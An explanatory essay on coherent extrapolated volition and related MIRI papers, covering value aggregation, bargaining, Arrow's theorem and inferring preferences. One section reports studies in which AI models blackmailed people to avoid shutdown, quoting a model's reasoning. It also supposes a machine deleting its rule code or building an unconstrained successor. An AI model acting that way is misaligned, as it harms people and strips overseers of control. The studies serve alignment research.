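# Elaborations of Coherent Extrapolated Volition by MIRI Authors, 2010 to 2013

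## What is coherent extrapolated volition, and what did Tarleton add?

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about which goals to give a superintelligent AI, a machine far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky published it in 2004 through the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act on those wishes where they agree, rather than on a moral code written by its programmers.

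Between 2010 and 2013, authors at the institute tried to connect coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to academic work. Nick Tarleton presented it in 2010 as an approach to machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines act in morally acceptable ways. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) drew on moral philosophy and cognitive science to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommended extrapolating them. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, and Chris Williamson then asked in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) whether objections that philosophers had raised against similar theories of what is good for a person also defeat CEV. A related paper, Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), gives a mathematical design for an agent that starts uncertain about its goals and learns them from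 experience.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. To find it, a helper takes Fred as he is, adds the fact that the diamond is in box B, and predicts what he would then choose. This process is extrapolation, and here the step is so small that it is easy to miss. To predict what Fred would want a superintelligent AI to do, the helper has to add much more, including answers to moral questions that Fred does not yet know how to ask.

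To extrapolate everyone's volition, the AI in CEV first models each person's mind in as much detail as the task needs. It then predicts how that mind would judge if the person knew more, had more time to think, and were closer to who they wish they were. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought. To illustrate the last change, suppose Fred intends to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to be free of it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This example is easy because Fred's principles and hopes agree. When a person's principles and hopes conflict,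 someone must decide which should be used to correct the other.

The extrapolated people also grow up together. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate each person in isolation, because people change one another's minds, often for the better. He concedes that nobody can predict these interactions in detail, but thinks an estimate for the whole population might be enough. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree with some proposition.

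How far to trust a prediction depends on three quantities. "Spread" is unpredictability. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when a person would complain whether or not they were given a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The AI acts where many volitions agree strongly, with little spread or muddle and without strong opposition. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

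Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolation would produce some agreement, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning that it would remove. He also argues that hatreds cancel while goodwill adds up. For example, Israelis and Palestinians may each want the other side to lose, whereas someone like Gandhi wishes everyone well. If humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the programmers may try a few other plausible definitions of "want", but they may not force an answer, and the attempt should then fail visibly and safely.

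### A process to run first

Yudkowsky describes CEV as an "initial dynamic", the process that runs first to find out which goals a superintelligent AI should have. Its output might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. While drafting the essay, he mistakenly treated CEV as a plan for how such an AI should govern, noticed the mistake two days later and left the correction in the text. Muehlhauser put the idea more concretely in the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, an exchange with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He describes a first AI that learns human values, extrapolates them, and uses the result to build a utility function for a more powerful successor. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is.

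Yudkowsky separates the initial dynamic from a description of a good society, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". He would like such a society to have, for example, a small set of background rules that people can understand. But views like this are guesses, and building them into the design would make it more complicated and be hard to undo. If humanity would want these rules on reflection, a decent initial dynamic will lead to them without programmers specifying them.

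After distinguishing the initial dynamic from the Nice Place to Live, Yudkowsky assigns his own rules about coherence, including the caution about saying yes, to the Nice Place to Live. An initial dynamic that required broad compromise for every change could never agree to drop the requirement. He writes that the rules "might make an appearance" in the initial dynamic if they do not clog it. The text that introduced CEV therefore leaves it unclear whether the initial dynamic would weigh agreement against opposition, which is the best-known part of the proposal.

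The moral case for the design is that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligent AI and feared making a mistake. He would not tell them to build in their present convictions, so he concludes that he should not build in his own. Although 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, he declines to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expects that he would get at least three of ten rights wrong. The safeguard he allows is an off switch, possibly held by a "Last Judge" who looks at the result and may only accept or refuse it.

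### Tarleton and machine ethics

Yudkowsky wrote for people who already shared his worries, while Tarleton had to explain to machine ethicists why their usual methods might fall short. He had begun doing so a year earlier in *Machine ethics and superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009). Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton pointed out that the field mostly considers robots with abilities between those of present machines and humans, and assumes that designers improve them step by step within a human society. Those assumptions make the problem much easier, since people can notice a bad design and replace it, but they may not hold for an agent that matches or exceeds human ability.

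*Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (Tarleton 2010) recommends Yudkowsky's proposal for agents of that kind. It argues that programming in one normative theory (a general account of what is right) would raise many philosophical difficulties and immediate ethical ones. It proposes that designers instead build a system that discovers which goals we would, on reflection, want such agents to have.

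Tarleton compares this with the methods that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had proposed for artificial moral agents. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach 2005) distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. A top-down designer programs a particular ethical view from the start. A bottom-up designer builds a machine that learns ethics by dealing with its surroundings and other agents, much as a child does. A hybrid approach combines the two.

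CEV's designers fix a procedure in advance, as in top-down ethics, and the machine learns the content from people, as in bottom-up ethics. An ordinary bottom-up learner picks up the moral judgments that people make or the conduct that they praise. CEV instead uses present people as evidence for judgments they have not yet made, which might condemn a good deal of what they now praise.

Muehlhauser and Helm explain why they would not trust a superintelligent AI that had learned ethics from examples. They repeat a story that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told in 1992, in which the army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, even on photographs outside its training set, but then failed on new pictures of trees without tanks. The original tank pictures had all been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.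 The story may well be apocryphal, but a machine can still fit every example and have learned the wrong rule, and a very powerful machine will create situations unlike any of its examples. CEV has the same problem, because an AI must also learn its models of human minds from data, and a model that fits how people choose today may go wrong once the AI extrapolates fifty years of reflection. But CEV requires the machine to answer a different kind of question, such as how a given person would judge something after learning a fact. That is a matter of prediction, at least in principle, and a cautious system can stop when its predictions vary widely.

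In two passages that Muehlhauser and Williamson quote, Tarleton makes the proposal more definite. In one, Tarleton explains that CEV is meant to extrapolate humanity's volition a single time and then act on the result, and that this first extrapolation might produce goals we would willingly give to a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky had left more room for humanity to revise the process in successive rounds. A single extrapolation is easier to state and keeps the initial dynamic from becoming a permanent government, but it makes getting that one run right more important.

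### Extrapolate first, negotiate afterwards

The other passage describes a variant called "Individual Extrapolated Volition followed by Negotiation". Each person's preferences are first corrected for factual error and developed through reflection, separately from everyone else's. The extrapolated people then meet and negotiate one combined utility function for the AI.

Tarleton's variant replaces the least clear part of Yudkowsky's scheme, the simulation of billions of people growing up together, which Muehlhauser and Helm single out as especially vulnerable. But people who reflect alone lose whatever they would have learned from each other, which was the purpose of simulating them together. Yudkowsky also objected that a process that begins by giving each person a separate sphere has no way to revise the rules between spheres, so the programmers must get those rules right for ever. Under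 a collective process, humanity could still choose separate spheres. Tarleton's variant partly answers this objection, because its negotiators write a single set of goals and could agree to rewrite the rules between spheres, though not the rules under which they negotiated.

Those rules matter a great deal, as an example with two people shows. Ann values outcome X at 10 and outcome Y at 4. Ben values X at 2 and Y at 6. If they don't agree, each gets a default worth 0. Their preferences could be combined by adding their values for each outcome, or by multiplying their gains over the default, as the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining.

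| Rule | X | Y | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 + 2 = 12 | 4 + 6 = 10 | X |
| Sum, Ben's numbers tripled | 10 + 6 = 16 | 4 + 18 = 22 | Y |
| Nash product | 10 × 2 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 | Y |
| Nash product, Ben's numbers tripled | 10 × 6 = 60 | 4 × 18 = 72 | Y |
| Nash product, Ann's default at 3 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 1 × 6 = 6 | X |

Tripling Ben's numbers does not change what he wants. He would make the same choices as before, including choices between gambles, just as a room stays equally warm when someone reads its temperature in Fahrenheit. But the tripling reverses which outcome has the larger sum. The Nash product still favors the same outcome, because both products triple. Its weakness is that it depends on the default, which is what each person gets by walking away. If Ann's default rises from 0 to 3, nearly as much as Y would give her, the product favors X instead of Y. The shift is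 smaller if the two can agree on a lottery between X and Y. The lottery with the highest product then gives X a probability of 5/12 with the first default and 2/3 with the second.

So whoever would lose least if a negotiation failed has the advantage in it. If the default is the world as it stands, that favours people who are already rich or powerful. A default that looks fairer can be far worse. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where Yudkowsky restated CEV in 2016, has a 2023 note about one such default, a lottery that gives every participant an equal chance of becoming dictator. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with the objection. Suppose 1% of people truly want a hell for everyone else, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and everybody else would choose heaven for all. For the other 99%, the expected value of failure is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100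 = −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. They would do better to give the 1% every resource in return for a promise to do no harm.

### Can brain measurements settle it?

In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm are hopeful about combining people's preferences, despite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. He proved that no such rule can accept every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, decide between any two options solely by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. An older paradox shows that majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

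According to the footnote, the theorem is a severe problem only for ordinal preferences, which rank options. Cardinal preferences also specify how much one option is preferred to another, and neuroscientists have found that the brain encodes value cardinally, in the firing rates of neurons.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal numbers do not avoid Arrow's theorem unless they can be compared between people. The zero and the unit of Ben's scale are arbitrary, so his 2 for X and 6 for Y could as well be 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000. Suppose the group's choice between X and Y may depend only on the numbers for X and Y, and must not change when someone relabels a scale. Then the only usable information in Ben's numbers is that Y ranks above X, which is an ordinal preference, so Arrow's theorem applies again. (The Nash product avoids the theorem by violating one of Arrow's conditions, because its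 choice between X and Y also depends on the default.) Economists who rank outcomes by everybody's utility numbers openly accept the need for comparability. As *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* explains, their framework presupposes that the numbers compare well-being between people as well as within one life.

One could try to put Ann's and Ben's preferences on a common scale by assuming that equal firing rates in their brains mean equal value. That is an ethical assumption about how to count people, and no recording could confirm it. The evidence that Muehlhauser and Helm cite also counts against it, since the brain usually encodes value relative to a reference point that shifts with attention and with what the person owns. There is also no brain in which to measure the preferences that Ann would have after fifty years of reflection. The footnote therefore eases the problem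 raised by Arrow's theorem only if we already know how to compare Ann's preferences with Ben's, and Muehlhauser and Helm list that comparison among the unsolved difficulties elsewhere in the same paper.

Yudkowsky's own rule also requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. As Baum (2020) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, a strong preference held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak one held by 60% only if strength means the same thing for different people. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. If two such people were on opposite sides, their preferences would count as infinitely strong in opposite directions, and capping that strength would misrepresent both.

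### Whose values count?

Baum argues more broadly that humanity has no single aggregate view for an AI to find. Many are possible, depending on whose values the designers include and how they measure and combine them. Baum searched the literature for earlier work that discussed CEV in connection with social choice (the theory of deriving group decisions from individual views) and found only a brief discussion by Tarleton.

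The starkest of these choices is whom to include. Children under 15 are about a quarter of living people. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive, and people today tend to discount their interests. Animals can suffer but cannot vote, and AIs, if they counted, could copy themselves until they outvoted everyone. Baum insists that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because any process for deciding who counts must start with a group whose views already count, as when American men voted to give women the vote.

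Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision, but argues that a narrow start can correct itself. If the process begins with living humans, and they would on reflection want chimpanzees to count, they can extend the vote in the next round, whereas programmers who included chimpanzees from the outset might lock in a mistake. The same argument would equally justify starting with the programmers alone, who could extend the vote to everyone else if that seemed right on reflection. The Arbital page admits this and gives a different reason for starting with all living people. Everyone now alive can feel cheated, object and fight over the project, so "all living people" is the obvious line on which to settle. A commenter there disputed that this line is obvious, arguing that a rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, that a traditionalist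 could propose counting the dead, and that equal votes would strip power from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.

That reply is hard to rebut on its own terms. If the aim is to prevent a fight, people's shares should depend on their power to start one, which would make the shares unequal. Equal votes need a moral defence, and designers who give one put some of their own ethics into the machine, as Baum says they must.

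### CEV since 2004

The Arbital version is more cautious about when to use CEV. It defines CEV as what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as the AI can, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It no longer lists growing up together among the main changes. Yudkowsky still regards CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligent AI, provided its builders are extremely confident that they can aim it at a complicated target. They would not be that confident the first time, because the goal is open-ended and refers to itself, and a machine would need to learn to interpret even "know more". The first advanced AI should therefore carry out some limited task that removes the immediate danger, and the people involved might agree in advance to use CEV for the second.

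Yudkowsky has also changed his position on how to guard against a cruel majority. In 2004 he would allow little more than an off switch. On the later page, he has the AI extrapolate the project's contributors separately and give them a yes-or-no vote on the result for humanity. If they reject it, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they held unchecked power, and the contributors vote again. If they reject the second result, the system shuts down. This protects against the worst outcomes by giving a few people a veto, which Yudkowsky had tried hard to avoid in the original essay, apart from the off switch. In the 2023 note, he doubts that unenhanced humans should try to implement CEV at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

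## Why extrapolate human values instead of programming a moral theory?

Muehlhauser and Helm argue against programming the best available moral theory into a machine, although this is more direct than asking the machine to work out what people would want on reflection. They say it would end badly whichever theory the programmers chose, at least if the machine were powerful enough to remake the world. They also doubt that anyone can write a much better theory soon, because people do not know their own values. They announced the argument in 2011 as *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, but MIRI's version of the chapter is titled "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics".

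They avoid the word "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with good qualities such as honesty. They use the term "machine superoptimizer" instead, meaning a machine extremely capable of achieving its goals, whatever those are.

### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppably powerful genie who announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles covering every situation. It will enforce those principles throughout the universe forever. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone describes to it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told and might polish a dish until it is as thin as paper.

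Two properties make the genie dangerous. "Superpower" means it can reach its goals by methods no human would expect. "Literalness" means it recognises only precise specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps. They argue that a superoptimizer would have both properties.

Philosophers have found repugnant implications in every moral theory so far, but these do little harm while humans are in charge. Someone who believes promises bind absolutely will still miss a lunch appointment to save the victim of a car crash, whereas a superintelligence programmed with that rule would keep the appointment.

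### Four kinds of goal

According to the neuroscience Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations. A machine told to maximize pleasure could alter our brains to add as much gloss as possible to one experience that takes few resources to provide, such as lying still on the ground. If its programmers defined pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each with its reward signal at its maximum.

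A machine told to minimize human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy desires would be hindered by inconsistencies within each person's preferences and conflicts between different people's preferences, but it could remove both by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

Fixed rules fail for different reasons, since they can conflict or leave situations uncovered. If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, they are obstacles to those goals, and the machine could delete the code that contains them or build a second machine without that code. If the programmers instead make "do not harm humans" one of the goals, they have to define "harm" and "human", and defining harm as pain raises the same problems as defining pleasure.

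Not all of these failures come from a machine taking its theory too literally. A machine that kills everyone to end suffering is applying its theory correctly, and the philosopher R. N. Smart raised the same objection in 1958. A convinced hedonist might also accept the universe of tiny blissful minds. Muehlhauser and Helm infer that we value more than pleasure because most people find that outcome repulsive, so their test relies on the same intuitions that philosophers already use to argue against one another's theories.

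Whether a machine built to satisfy desires would rewire people depends on whose desires count, and when. Rewiring people raises the machine's score only if the score depends on what they want afterwards. If it depends on what they want today, rewiring them scores badly, because most people don't want to be rewired. Muehlhauser and Helm do not draw this distinction, but their own proposal needs it, because a machine that could alter people before extrapolating their values could take the same shortcut.

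They concede that they cannot show that every moral theory fails, and they invite readers to test the rest, from Kantian ethics to virtue theories. Readers can test extrapolation the same way. A genie asked to find out what you would want if you "knew more" might teach you every telephone number in the world. Extrapolation is therefore safer than a moral theory only if programmers can specify it better, or if the machine is less literal than the genie.

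### Learning from cases

Programmers could let the machine learn ethics from examples instead of writing a moral theory. Muehlhauser and Helm fear that it would learn the wrong rule, as a neural network did in their story about tanks. Nobody has traced that story to an original experiment.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) now provides better evidence. The paper describes experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, using fictional scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically for the sake of its goal, such as by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant refused very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about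 3%.

In another set of transcripts, which looked much less like the tests, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on three million tokens (fragments of words) of this advice helped as much as training on 85 million tokens of refusals with reasoning, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why. This cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written with blackmail in mind.

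So training on cases close to the test generalized poorly, much as Muehlhauser and Helm feared. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training in good behaviour can still adopt different values, depending on which statement of principles they learned about beforehand. The examples alone did not determine which principle the model took from them.

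The evidence gives less support to the remedy in the 2012 chapter. The chapter concludes that "goal system designs must be explicit to be safe", whereas the training that carried over best consisted of explanations in ordinary prose, which are far from a precise specification. This result is encouraging for present models, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test, and a superoptimizer would create many such situations.

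### Would the machine be so literal?

Matthew Barnett thinks language models should have changed minds about this. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. He claims that MIRI's authors expected it to be hard to extract from an AI a function that people could query about the value of any outcome, and that GPT-4 came close to providing one. He does not claim they believed an advanced AI would fail to understand human values.

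Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. In his view, teaching an AI to predict what people value is a separate task from "getting a shape into the AI's preferences". The complexity of human values makes this harder because developers must put something complicated into the preferences by a method that is already unreliable. Another participant suggested that the complicated part might now be short, since a program could ask GPT what is good. Someone replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Others asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts human preferences and does not share them.

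The genie's literalness can mean that the machine does not understand common sense, or that it understands but does not care. Only the second is still a reasonable expectation, and the blackmail tests provide direct evidence of it. Kutasov and colleagues reprint typical reasoning from a model facing shutdown. The model writes that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail" and decides to do it anyway, so its definition of blackmail was not the problem.

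This weakens the genie as an argument about wording, but it hardly helps a programmer who wants to install a moral theory. If an AI told to maximize pleasure behaves decently because it understands what its makers meant, then its decency comes from that understanding and the theory contributes almost nothing. Barnett thinks the complexity of value shows that AIs must learn human values instead of having them written in by hand, and Muehlhauser and Helm agree.

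### Do people know what they value?

Muehlhauser and Helm cite psychological research, beginning with an experiment on faces, to show that people can't look inward, identify their values and write them down for the machine.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. (Muehlhauser and Helm describe the participants as male, but 70 were female.) In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including swaps they reported only later, they detected no more than 26%. People with unlimited time noticed more often than those with two or five seconds, but the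 similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Independent raters found participants' explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some participants praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Other explanations matched the face originally chosen. One participant said she had chosen a solemn face because the woman smiled, which was true of the face she had actually picked. Muehlhauser and Helm use almost the same example, with the faces reversed, as a case of invented reasons.

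The experiment shows that people can sincerely give false reasons for a choice. It is weaker evidence about whether they had a preference before they chose, and a judgment of strangers' faces made in a few seconds is very different from a person's deepest values. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about what causes the effect.

Later research has weakened Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence on moral judgment. They write that our moral judgments shift significantly with the smell of fresh bread, a fart spray too faint to notice, and whether we feel clean. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments on disgust that had nothing to do with the act being judged. On average, disgust made condemnation slightly harsher, by 0.11 standard deviations, and the effect was largest for tastes and smells. After correcting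 for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they estimated the effect at −0.01. A 2024 paper, *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, still treats it as an open question whether the effect can be found reliably.

The evidence on cleanliness is no stronger. In a 2008 study, people who had washed their hands or read words about purity judged wrongdoing more leniently, but a later replication found no such difference. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* defends the original study, arguing that 41% of answers in the replication were "extremely wrong", against 28% in the original, which left less room for an effect to appear. The paper that Muehlhauser and Helm cite for cleanliness, by Zhong, Strejcek and Sivanathan, reported the opposite effect, with clean people judging more harshly. Their source for the bread example is a 1994 paper on how pleasant smells affect helping and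 task performance, not moral judgment.

The argument does not depend on these studies, because it requires only that nobody can state their values completely and consistently. The long record of failed moral theories is better evidence for that than the experiments on smell. If passing smells barely affect our moral judgments, the case for extrapolation is slightly stronger, because extrapolation has to start from the judgments people make now.

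### Wishes about wishes

The proposal to extrapolate human values begins with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Ryan lost his sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury and would like it back. All three would change their values if they could, so a machine that served their present desires would be serving desires they don't fully endorse.

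Muehlhauser and Helm suggest using the values people would hold in "reflective equilibrium". A person reaches this state by adjusting particular preferences to fit general policies about what to want, and adjusting policies that clash with preferences they won't give up, until the preferences and policies agree. For example, Mary might adopt a policy of wanting only healthy food, notice that it rules out her grandmother's birthday dinners, and relax it. This approach, like CEV, belongs to a family that philosophers call ideal preference or full information theories.

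MIRI authors list several advantages of extrapolating human values. Almost by definition, the machine would act on considered wants instead of passing ones, and moral progress could continue after the programmers had finished. They also predict that extrapolation may remove contradictions among a person's values, make those values simpler, and bring different people's values closer together. For example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learn that neither Jesus nor Allah exists, their desires may converge somewhat.

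They may, but losing a belief does not tell Johnny what to care about next, and the example works only if both religions are false. The hope that extrapolation will make values simpler is even weaker. Muehlhauser and Helm ask whether someone free to choose their preferences would still demand regular ice cream. They might not, but people who learn more about music or wine usually come to care about more distinctions. The machine would also still have to deal with the complexity of present values, since it has to represent them well enough to predict how they would change.

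When Muehlhauser posted a draft of the chapter for comment, one reader complained that it spent a long time on the problem and very little on what a solution must look like. The published version ends with open questions about which extrapolation procedure to use and why, whose values to include, how far those values would converge, and whether a computer could carry out the procedure at all, let alone without doing serious harm. Two others are how a machine could keep the extrapolated values while it improves itself, and how well our values would survive an imperfect extrapolation. The last question may be the most important, because every real extrapolation will be imperfect. If small errors in the procedure lead to a world that nobody wants, extrapolation fails the genie test as badly as hedonism does.

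### A hidden utility function

Muehlhauser and Helm do propose a first step. Economists have long tried to infer a person's utility function from their choices, but this is difficult because people choose inconsistently. For example, they choose differently when the same options are described in other words. One existing method treats these inconsistencies as random noise around a true utility function. Muehlhauser and Helm think neuroscience offers a better approach.

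The brain appears to have more than one way of valuing actions. A "model-free" system repeats whatever brought a reward before, even when circumstances have changed. A "model-based" system predicts what an action will lead to and values it accordingly, which takes more computation. Perhaps the model-based system contains a fairly consistent utility function, and behaviour looks incoherent because the model-free system often overrides it. If so, researchers could read a person's values directly from the model-based system and use neuroscience to predict when the model-free system would interfere. Muehlhauser and Helm regard this as only a first step towards extrapolating those values.

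A mathematical result shows why the MIRI authors were right to look beyond behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which contains all of the person's biases and turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, called the policy π, and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. Suppose Mary eats cake whenever someone offers it, and declining is worth 0 to her.

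| Account of Mary | What eating cake is worth to her | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | Takes the better option | Eats |
| Ruled by habit | −1 | Habit overrides her judgment | Eats |
| Perverse | −1 | Takes the worse option | Eats |
| Indifferent | 0 | Eats, whatever the options are worth | Eats |

Watching Mary for longer does not help, because each account can fit whatever she does next. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. This ambiguity matters when a machine acts for someone. Regret is the gap between what the machine achieves for that person and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the machine does, its regret would be at least half the largest possible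 under some reward function that fits everything it has observed.

Surprisingly, the paper finds that preferring the simplest explanation does not favour the sensible account of Mary, even though the perverse one seems absurd. The paper measures an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate Mary's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent account contains almost nothing else, so it is close to the minimum. Two sign changes turn the rational account into the perverse one: every reward is reversed, and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever reward it receives. The changes cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. The result holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, a notion nobody has managed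 to define, because one can always invent a language in which the sensible account is short.

Asking Mary does not solve this problem either, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret. To learn from it, the machine must assume that she is honest and knows her own reasons, and the experiment with the faces gives some grounds for doubting that she knows them.

### Could neuroscience supply what behaviour cannot?

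Brain recordings contain more information than behaviour does, so the theorem does not rule out the proposal by Muehlhauser and Helm. A scanner might show whether habit or deliberation led Mary to eat the cake one afternoon, which would separate the first two rows of the table. It could also reveal an indifferent planner, if nothing in her brain compared the options.

But the recordings need interpreting. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, certain neurons fire faster for actions with a higher expected value, and the brain often carries out the action with the highest rate. A theorist could instead call the same signal expected harm and conclude that the brain often picks the most harmful action. Nearly everyone would rightly reject this, because they assume that a signal that consistently drives choice probably has something to do with wanting. That assumption is good, but it doesn't come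 from the recordings.

Treating the model-based system as the person's real values is harder to justify. Huckleberry Finn reasons that he ought to turn in the runaway slave Jim, but finds that he can't do it. Most readers believe that his sympathy was wiser than his reasoning, and they would not want a machine to extract his values from the reasoning alone. The model-based system also plans towards outcomes, and something has to make those outcomes worth reaching. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, the brain's reward system continually adjusts the outputs of both valuation systems, so even a perfectly consistent planner might only be pursuing what the person has learned to find rewarding.

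Armstrong and Mindermann compare the difficulty to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They would build such premises into the machine, perhaps starting from the fact that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Once someone has decided that Mary's habits are errors, neuroscience could help count them. Muehlhauser and Helm leave that decision to what Mary would endorse on reflection, but the machine was supposed to work that out from scans of her brain.

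## Could an idealised version of a person tell an AI what that person values?

Philosophers asked what people would want on reflection long before anyone proposed that an AI work it out, and some hold that the answer determines what is good for a person. Muehlhauser and Williamson turned to this debate because an AI may have to extrapolate individuals' values before it can extrapolate humanity's. They call the results personal CEV and global CEV. Tarleton's variant, in which people reflect alone and then negotiate, needs a personal CEV for everyone before the negotiation can begin. If a better-informed version of a person cannot speak for that person, any result that relies on that version is doubtful too.

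### From desires to advisors

Several philosophers have proposed that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would advise you to pursue. Connie Rosati called these "ideal advisor" theories in 1995. They address problems with two simpler theories. The simplest says that your good is whatever you desire, which fails if you want to drink from a glass that you think holds water but that actually holds bleach. The other says that your good is what you would desire if you were fully informed. This handles the bleach but fails if you want to go to the cinema and don't know when the film starts. It would be good for you to look up the time, but a fully informed version of you would have no desire to look, because that version already knows.

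Peter Railton's 1986 version is among the most influential. He imagines a person who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and who reasons without error. The person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation from that standpoint. For example, the improved person may know all the film times, but he can still see that his ordinary self needs to look them up.

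CEV closely resembles this, though Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an idealised person from an extrapolated one. An idealised person has certain perfections, such as knowing every logical truth, however they acquired them. An extrapolated person is what someone would become after particular changes, such as a year of reading, and need not be perfect in any way. CEV and some ideal advisor theories use extrapolation. An extrapolated Mary is easier to believe in as still being Mary than an idealised one, but her advice may depend on which books she read first.

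Muehlhauser and Williamson put more weight on a difference in purpose. Ideal advisor theorists usually want to define what it is for something to be good for someone, so they need a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV only has to help an AI estimate with reasonable accuracy what is good for someone, so it can be useful despite small errors.

But an estimate needs a defined target. When Muehlhauser and Williamson posted their paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared the problem to writing a chess program. Telling a program to make good moves is useless. Once the programmer has defined winning as a position that a computer can recognise, the program can search for moves that lead there, and a slow computer can approximate the search. Personal CEV has no equivalent definition unless the ideal advisor provides one, and in that case objections to ideal advisors are objections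 to the target itself.

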